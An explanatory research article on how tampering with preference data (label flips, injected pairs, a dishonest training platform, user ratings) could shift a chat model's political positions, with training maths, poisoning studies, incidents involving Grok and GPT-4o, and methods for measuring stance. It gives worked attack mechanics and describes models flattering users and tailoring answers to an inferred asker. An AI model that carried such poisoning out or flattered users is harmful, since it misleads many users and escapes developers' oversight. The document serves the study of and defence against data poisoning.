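# Shifting a language model's political and social positions by tampering with preference data

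## What is preference data, and how can changing it change a model's opinions?

Preference data is a collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person or another AI model judged better. Developers of chat models use these pairs late in training to turn a system that continues text into one that gives helpful answers. The pairs also affect how the model answers questions people disagree about. A model's position (or stance) on a contested political or social question is the side it takes, or leans towards, across many wordings of that question. Someone who alters enough of the pairs about the question may be able to shift that position, which would change the answers every later user gets.

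For example, a prompt might ask whether a city should cap rent increases. One response supports the cap, arguing that it protects current tenants from sudden rises. The other opposes it, arguing that caps discourage building and upkeep. A labeller picks the second. The table shows this pair and two ways of tampering with it.

| | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Should our city cap rent increases? | Opposes the cap | Favours the cap |
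| The same pair after a label flip | Should our city cap rent increases? | Favours the cap | Opposes the cap |
| An injected pair, added to the dataset | What would help renters here? | Recommends a cap | Recommends more building |

A label flip swaps which response is marked as chosen without changing the text. Injection adds new text, usually as whole pairs, though rewriting a response in an existing pair also counts as injection. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, similarly distinguish earlier attacks that manipulated labels from attacks that added entirely new pairs.

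Nothing in the original pair marks it as political. The labeller may have disliked the cap or found the second answer clearer. Training uses only the texts and the label, not the labeller's reason. If most of the chosen answers about rent control oppose it, a model can learn to oppose it too, whatever the labellers had in mind.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

A chat model begins as a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text and can produce arguments on either side of most disputes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. The method is old now, but it shows the stages of training clearly.

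In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote such examples, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The second stage collects preferences. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, because every response can be compared with every other. This dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even untampered preference data contains many contradictions. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the finished model mostly reflected the preferences of their own contractors and researchers.

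Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Best-of-Venom* that developers often use public preference datasets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as preference training, with the chosen responses as the examples to imitate. In that case, the model is trained first to imitate an injected answer and then to prefer answers like it.

### How a comparison becomes a score

To learn from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects "this answer beat that one" to a number. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

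$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. The function $r$ gives each response a score, called its reward. The exponential function is written $e^z$ or $\exp(z)$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the first response gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

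Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the SFT model, altered at the end to output a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

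Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with adjustable weights $\phi$. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones.

A label flip exchanges $y_w$ and $y_l$ in this formula, so training on the same two texts now moves their scores in the opposite direction. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the loss's slope, which equals the probability that the reward model gives to the outcome the label contradicts. Suppose the model scores the answer against the cap one point higher than the other answer. The size of the slope is then 0.27 for an honest label that agrees with this ranking and 0.73 for a flipped label. Each label that goes against the prevailing pattern therefore has more effect than one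 that confirms it.

A simplified example shows how flipping labels differs from injecting new pairs. A dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 concern rent control and compare much the same two answers. The answer opposing rent control wins in 70 of the 100. The loss is then lowest when that answer scores $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85 points, above its rival. Flipping 20 of the 70 produces a tie and closes the gap in scores. Reaching a tie by injection takes 40 new pairs, because each one adds a win for one answer without removing a win from the other. However, an attacker who injects pairs can choose their wording, and real pairs on an issue vary a great deal, so a real attack may not follow this two-to-one ratio.

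The same example shows why a small poisoning rate, the share of tampered pairs in the whole dataset, can be misleading. Flipping 20 pairs changes only 0.2% of the dataset, but 20% of its pairs about rent control.

### Training against the reward model: PPO

With a reward model in hand, developers can go back to the language model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method, which means that the model improves by trial and feedback. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is:

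$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The first half of the formula is therefore the average score of the model's own answers. In the second half, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, normally the SFT model, which serves as a reference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the trained model differs from the reference. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over answers the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Beta ($\beta$) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

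Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. The penalty isn't aimed at opinions, but it resists any change in them, including one that an attacker wants.

A lower beta lets the same preference data move the model further from the reference model. The objective has an exact ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to oppose the rent cap as to favour it, and a tampered reward model scores the favourable answer half a point higher. With beta at 0.5, the odds end up close to even. With beta at 0.1, the model favours the cap by about 49 to 1. Actual training usually stops short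 of the ideal solution, but lowering beta still shifts the model in the same direction.

In PPO, tampered pairs affect the language model only through the reward model, which is trained on them and then scores the language model's answers. The attacker did not write those answers and may never have seen the prompts. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of which had human labels.

Some developers replace PPO with a simpler procedure called Best-of-N. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains to imitate it. Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N in their poisoning experiments. As with PPO, the preference pairs shape the reward model's scores, and those scores shape the language model's answers.

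### Training on the pairs directly: DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the ideal solution just described and turns it around. If the best model for a given reward is known, then the reward can be worked out from the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

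$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log c_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log c_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad c_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

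The ratio $c_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response has become since preference training began, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. The loss falls when the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected response's. The loss still includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, through that model's probabilities in the ratios and through beta.

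At the first step of training, the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and honest and flipped pairs have equal weight. After that, a pair's weight shrinks if the model ranks its two responses as labelled and grows if the model ranks them the other way. If honest pairs dominate at first, the flipped pairs end up as a minority, but each has more weight than an honest pair. The reward-model loss has the same property, so this property can't be used to determine whether DPO or PPO is easier to tamper with.

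### Changing only a small part of the model: LoRA

Both methods can adjust every weight in the model, but that takes a lot of memory, and many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product gets added to it:

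$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{m}BA$$

The rank $m$ is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complicated the change can be, while $\alpha$ scales its size. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank of 16 leaves only about 131,000 numbers to train, or 0.8%. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, describe LoRA as widely used in the reinforcement learning of language models, often with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in its documentation, *LoRA primer*, that in reinforcement learning LoRA does as well as training all the weights, even at small ranks.

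### Attacks with and without a trigger

A triggered attack, or backdoor, ties the change in behaviour to a set phrase or feature in the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues cite an example by Rando and Tramèr, who added a trigger word to prompts in the training data and paired it with harmful outputs. A user who knows the word can then get past the model's safety training, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. An untriggered attack is meant to change the answers that everyone gets, with no special word in the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues use this kind of attack to try to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Planned Parenthood or Coca-Cola, favourably or unfavourably. They measure mentions of the entity and the sentiment of those mentions, which is close to measuring the model's position on an issue but not the same.

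An attack meant to change a model's position for all its users has to work without a trigger. The attacker does not control what people type, and people who want to know about rent control will not type a code word. Using "rent control" itself as the trigger would reach some of them, but a position by definition holds across different wordings, and this trigger would miss someone who asks whether landlords should be free to charge what they like.

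A backdoor's rare trigger word appears in no untampered pair, so nothing in the clean data teaches the model to behave differently when the word is present. An untriggered attack on rent control has to outweigh any untampered pairs on rent control in the dataset, as well as any lean the model has from earlier training. There is therefore no reason to expect the number of pairs that plants a backdoor to be enough to shift a position. An untriggered change is also visible to anyone who asks the model about the issue.

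### Does a slanted model change anyone's mind?

Changing a model's opinions matters less if those opinions barely influence users, and the best recent test found very little influence. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. Some got a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, some got an unmodified chatbot, and some got the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A model with a tampered position is more like the quiet chatbot, except that it would push every user the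 same way, including those who already agree.

Effects on people's opinions are larger when they are dealing directly with the issue. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans questioned a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot about obscure policies. Most began by asking what the policy was, and opinions often moved towards the chatbot's slant, even across party lines. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a larger study in which slanted writing suggestions moved people almost half a point on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Kalla's figure is probably the better guide for the typical user, because contested policies come up only now and then in ordinary use. The case for studying tampering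 then rests on how many people a model reaches. One point is very little for one person, but a widely used model gives the same slant to all its users, and some elections are decided by less than that.

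## Who could tamper with preference data, and at what point?

Several people usually handle a preference pair before a model trains on it. Someone writes the prompt, a model or a person writes the two responses, someone picks the better one, and a company or volunteer stores the result and passes it on. An attacker's options depend on which of these jobs they hold. The table shows the access each group typically has, although arrangements vary between developers.

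| Who | Can they flip labels? | Can they inject text? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users whose votes become labels | Yes, with enough votes | Yes, by posting |
| Anyone who maintains or republishes a public dataset | Yes, any label in their copy | Yes |
| Paid annotators | Only on the pairs they receive | Only if the job includes writing prompts or responses |
| Users who rate a chatbot's answers | Only in the ratings they give | Partly: they write the prompt, but the model writes the response |
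| Whoever controls an AI judge | Yes, on every pair it labels | Only if they also supply the responses |
| The platform or vendor that runs the training | Yes, any label | Yes |

An annotator who deliberately picks the worse answer changes the dataset in the same way as someone who flips an honest label after it is recorded, even though the annotator never recorded an honest one.

### Public datasets

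Many preference datasets are free to download, and their labels come from different sources. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers compared a model's answers. UltraFeedback uses scores from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses Reddit votes instead of annotators. In each pair of comments on the same post, the one with more votes counts as the preferred response, provided it is not also the older one. Some of the comments come from Change My View, a forum where people argue about contested opinions.

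Anyone with a Reddit account could have influenced that dataset by posting or voting. They would have had to act before the builders collected the threads, without knowing which ones would be used. People who rig votes for ordinary political reasons could also affect the labels without thinking about language models.

Once a dataset is public, the risk comes from the people who handle copies of it. Developers often train on a version that a third party has cleaned or reformatted, and the third party could have changed anything in it. A developer who downloads an altered copy may not notice the changes without the original to compare it with or a provenance record, which lists who produced the data and what was done to it afterwards.

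### Paid annotators and AI judges

If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had split the labelling evenly, each would have provided about 2.5% of the labels, or two or three of every 100 pairs about rent control. One dishonest annotator would have had little influence on that issue, but would also have been hard to catch, since honest contractors often disagreed. The person who writes the annotators' instructions has far more power, because one sentence about how to judge answers on housing policy can affect every label on the subject.

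An AI judge further concentrates the power to tamper with labels, because whoever chooses the model or writes its instructions can slant them all at once. One judge tends to repeat the same bias throughout, while forty human labelers would disagree over some pairs. The judge may also have a political lean that nobody intended, and may pass it on through signals that a human reader can't see.

### Users who rate answers

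Chat services often let users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies train on these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after starting the launch. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it had made several other changes at the same time. Nobody had attacked the system, but honest ratings seem to have helped push the model in a direction OpenAI did not want.

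Other evidence suggests that user ratings are a poor guide to what a model should learn. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users favourably rated conversations that risked disempowering them, for example by distorting their beliefs. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. In public chat logs, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found people praising a model's answers to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. They presumably wanted something for themselves and weren't trying to change the model for everyone, but a developer who trained on those logs would still treat their praise as approval.

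### Tampering through ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested deliberate tampering by a user with an ordinary account. This attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings but cannot write the model's responses or alter anyone else's data. They ask questions that sometimes draw out the false statement they want and sometimes an accurate one, and they reward the false one. The researchers built datasets resembling the records such a user would leave, rather than attacking a live service. They checked separately that models would produce the desired text often enough. GPT-5 did so in 43% of samples, and the two smaller models in the study in 47% and 68%.

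The two models were Zephyr-7B, which produced the main results, and Qwen 2.5-7B, which served as a check. Both have about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Most of the training used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

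For comparison, the researchers first gave the attacker privileged access to put false statements directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open-ended questions. The next table shows the results when the attacker had only a user's access.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
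|---|---|---|
| Belief in a made-up animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after, depending on the attacker's prompts | No effect with up to 5,000 examples |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No effect with up to 5,000 examples |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

These were untriggered attacks, because the test questions did not include the attacker's special wording. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would have missed the tampering.

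Access made the biggest difference on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Someone who could write the training data got the false claims into almost every answer, while a user who could only prompt and rate mostly failed, even with 40% of the examples tampered. In an early test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. Adding clean data weakened the multiple-choice results much less. On the financial questions, 100 tampered examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones still gave a 73% success rate.

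Hillel and colleagues repeated the made-up animal experiment with DPO and described the effects as comparable to those of KTO, reporting 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. It is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either way it is far below 51% or 65%. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that a user could substantially change a model trained with DPO.

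None of these tests measured a political position. The code result may be the closest comparison, because the original model could already write both secure and insecure code, and the tampering only made one of them more common. A chat model can likewise argue for or against a rent cap. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than overriding a model's learned knowledge. But the clean data contained nothing about the made-up animal, whereas thousands of honest users might be rating answers about rent control, and their ratings could counteract the tampering. Experiments on injection and label flips address more directly how many tampered pairs it takes to outweigh those ratings.

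### The platform that runs the training

A company that trains models for customers receives the complete dataset and can change it after the customer has finished checking it. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a dishonest platform of this kind. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training with preferences and a reward model.) A classifier in the platform's software searches the customer's data for pairs related to a topic the attacker has chosen. The software then flips some or all of those pairs' labels and leaves the rest of the data alone. Customers working on other subjects get honest training, so the platform can look reliable in most tests.

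In the experiment's scenario, a customer wanted to reduce hate speech. The dataset had 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, and the classifier found hate speech in a quarter of them. Entezami and Naseh flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or all of that quarter, or about 6% to 25% of the whole dataset, and then trained two small reward models. With a quarter of the hate-speech pairs flipped, overall accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.7% for one model and from 66.7% to 65.6% for the other. A customer who looked only at overall accuracy might attribute drops of one or two points to chance. Even with all the hate-speech pairs flipped, accuracy fell only to 59.1% and 63.4%.

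Entezami and Naseh then used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, an old model, against the tampered reward models. The versions had between 117 million and 762 million weights. Scored with the untampered reward model, their answers shifted even when only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs had flipped labels. The scores generally fell, but not consistently, and the largest model's scores moved towards zero. Entezami and Naseh did not count how often the models produced hate speech or have people rate the answers. The study is good evidence that flipping labels on one topic can change a language model trained with PPO, without a trigger phrase, but it gives little idea of how large the change would be in a modern system.

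Flipping every pair on a topic would also work poorly for creating a political position. It suits hate speech because annotators tend to agree on which answer is worse. On a contested issue, it only reverses the labels' existing lean. If the answer opposing rent control wins 70 of 100 comparisons, flipping them all leaves it with 30 wins, and an even split stays even. To push a particular side, the platform would need to work out which side each response takes and flip only the labels that favor the other side.

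A dishonest platform could also alter the reward model or the finished language model instead of the preference data, in which case inspecting the data would not reveal the change. Entezami and Naseh point out that an attacker might also modify open-source training software. TRL, a library for preference training, had more than 8 million downloads by January 2025. Users can read the code, but many chose the library because they lack the expertise to write such code themselves, so they may struggle to judge whether it is safe.

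### Developers who steer their own models

A company can also use preference data to slant its own model. This is not tampering in the same sense, because the company has the authority to decide what the data should teach, but the effect on users could be just as large. Defences against unauthorised changes would not detect the slant, so outsiders have to rely on disclosure or on testing the model.

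The closest reported case of political steering through annotators involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* cites Business Insider for the claim that xAI instructs internal reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. If xAI uses those reviews in preference training, they could shift Grok's positions without any outsider's involvement, though how much they have done so is unclear. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that the workforce has since changed, with xAI cutting its general annotation team in September 2025 and beginning to hire specialist tutors.

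Apple faced a similar report in 2025. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises Politico's comparison of two sets of guidelines for about 200 people who label data for Apple at a contractor's office in Barcelona. The March 2025 version added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial disputes to a list of sensitive topics, and dropped sections on intolerance and systemic racism. Apple called claims of a shift in its approach false but did not deny the specific edits. The contractor said that none of the more than 70 updates it had received in a year changed any policy. Listing a topic as sensitive means that annotators should take more care over it, not that they should favour one side. Politico also found no change in how the model should ultimately behave regarding Donald Trump.

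Developers can change a model's answers more quickly by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, because this requires no training. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts from different dates. By 11 July 2025, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that Grok's slant came mainly from the prompts, and that its annotators' work contributed little, if any, by comparison.

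### Known incidents

Employees with access can also act without their company's approval. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the engineer blamed an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in violation of company policy. The replies stopped within hours. Tampered preference data would take longer to fix, because removing its effect means reverting to an earlier model or retraining.

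*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Musk also asked X users in June 2025 to post "politically incorrect" but true statements for Grok's training. The replies included false claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Anyone with an account could offer material this way, but it is unclear whether xAI used any of it, or at which stage of training.

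These incidents involved prompts, annotator guidelines and general training material, while the attacks by Hillel and colleagues and by Entezami and Naseh were experiments. None is a documented real-world attack on preference pairs meant to shift a model's political position, but such an attack could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after most of its standard tests and a trial with users had gone well, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

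## How is a model's position on an issue measured, and where does it start?

Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Entezami and Naseh measured a political position in their attacks. Measuring one is hard because a chat model can give opposite answers to the same question when the wording changes. To show that tampered data moved a model's position on rent control, a researcher needs a measurement that stays steady when the data is untouched, and has to know which side the model took before the tampering.

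### Ways of measuring a position

The most common method is forced choice. The researcher gives the model a statement and a fixed set of answers, usually running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and records the one it picks. Political orientation tests combine many such questions. The Political Compass Test has 62 and converts the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 orientation tests to 24 chat models. Nearly all the tests placed most of the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist, so the result depends partly on the test. An overall score is also a poor guide to a model's position on any single issue, because a model could reverse its position on rent control and its score on a 62-question test could barely change.

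Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave substantively different answers when forced to choose than when free to respond as they liked, and that the answers also changed with the method of forcing. Some models decline to choose at all. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 failed to give a valid answer 33% of the time, against an average of 11% for chat models. Researchers usually retry and then drop the missing answers, which biases the results unless refusals fall evenly on both sides. But when Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about the user's background, it gave usable answers to only 59% of prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

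A more realistic method is to ask for a free answer, such as a policy recommendation, and have a second model grade which side it takes. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found mostly left-leaning recommendations from chat models. This method depends on the judge being reliable. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three judges, which all agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral in only 70% to 78% of cases for seven open-weight models, and less often for three closed ones. The median of the three grades fell on the same side as human graders in 80.5% of a 200-answer sample. The free answers and the multiple-choice answers fell on the same side in 70.6% of matched cases, so a change of method can be mistaken for a change in the model's position.

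A researcher can also measure a model's position without asking it to write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the researcher can compare the log probabilities of two opposed statements, one for a rent cap and one against. This avoids refusals, the randomness of sampled answers, and the need for a judge. But a statement's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so one side may score higher simply because its phrasing is more familiar.

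Comparing log-probabilities between two models brings another difficulty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that very large differences can come from junk words that neither model would ever write. If a word's probability falls from one in a million to one in ten billion, its logarithm drops by 9.2. A word that falls from 60% to 30% loses only 0.7, though any user would notice the second change and nobody would notice the first. Their remedy weights each difference by the word's average probability under the two models, $p$ and $q$:

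$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The common word now scores −0.31 and the junk word almost zero. To test this measure, Christian and colleagues trained a model to favour ten words associated with authority. The measure identified those words better than any alternative they tried.

### How far answers move when nobody has tampered

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes. They began with a direct question, then tried adding an argument for the other side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the framing, and translating the question. The model's position stayed the same under every variation in 118 of 216 cases (55%). Just paraphrasing the direct question led every model to reverse its answer at least once. On the Aegean islands dispute,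 GPT-4o-mini backed Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Grok-3-mini changed its position on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19, so a margin of error calculated for one model may be far too small for another.

Some of this movement has a consistent direction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put matched questions to ten models, changing only the politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers shifted towards the side that uses the term. Swapping the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. The closed models varied widely. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Building a partisan assumption into the question had a larger effect than changing the terms (1.14 points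 versus 0.74 on a five-point scale). When models were told that the user was liberal or conservative, their answers to the two groups differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model.

A model's score may depend on who it infers is asking, even when the prompt doesn't identify the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. Adding a sentence that identified the asker as a conservative Republican cut this to between 14% and 43%. Identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%, and identifying the asker as an academic researcher changed almost nothing. When asked who was likely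 to ask such questions, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. On a smaller set of questions, they answered that the default asker wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it, but these results are consistent with the idea that a questionnaire that doesn't identify the asker partly measures agreement with an imagined academic.

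Research on tampering could mistake a change in a model's agreeableness for a change in its political position. Preference training can make a model more agreeable, as it seems to have done in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Such a model could score further left on a plain questionnaire and further right when the user is a Republican, even if no pair in its training data mentioned politics.

### What a sound test needs

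Measuring a model's position on an issue requires asking about it several times in different wordings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning, so that any tendency to agree regardless of content would cancel out. With 12 different instructions and 30 sampled answers to each prompt, every statement received 2,160 answers. These produce a score from −1 to 1, which is near either end if the answers consistently favor one side and near zero if they are inconsistent.

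A model trained on tampered preference pairs would probably shift from its original position whether or not the tampering had worked, so comparing it only with the original model is not a fair test. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. They checked each model's social and economic scores for every type of task, which made 32 comparisons for each kind of data. Political data produced a significant shift in 24 of the 32, and neutral data in 26.

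The right control is a second copy of the model, trained identically on the clean version of the data. Ideally, the researcher trains several copies on each version with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can also diverge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, in which the method compares two sets of answers from the same model and is at fault if it reports a difference.

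Researchers can also use unrelated issues as a control. Suppose the tampered model favours a rent cap in 58% of answers and the clean one in 40%, a gap of 18 points. If the tampered model's share of left-leaning answers is also 6 points higher on topics the attacker never touched, such as policing, then about 12 of the 18 points are specific to rent control. The other 6 could come from general drift or from the tampering spreading to other issues, and the researcher would need the repeated training runs to tell which.

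### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a researcher puts 200 independent prompts about rent control to a model, and half of the answers favour a cap. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured share and the true one, is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

The standard error for one model is about 3.5 percentage points. A second model has the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2} \times 3.5$, or about 5 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 10 points here.

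| Independent prompts | Standard error for one model | Difference needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

Even these figures are a little optimistic. If tampering moved the model by 10 points, a test with 200 prompts would miss it about half the time. The true shift would have to be about 14 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

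The 200 prompts carry less information if they aren't independent. If they are really 20 questions in ten wordings each, for example, a model that favours the cap in one wording will tend to favour it in the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same question, the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the difference needed rises to 23 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. Many evaluations seem to underestimate their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

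Giving both models the same prompts lowers the threshold. Any model will support a cap more on some questions than on others, and subtracting one model's answer from the other's on each question removes that variation. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls from 10 points to about 7. These calculations rely on a normal approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such methods understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. A 5-point shift measured on 100 prompts is therefore very weak evidence that the model's position changed.

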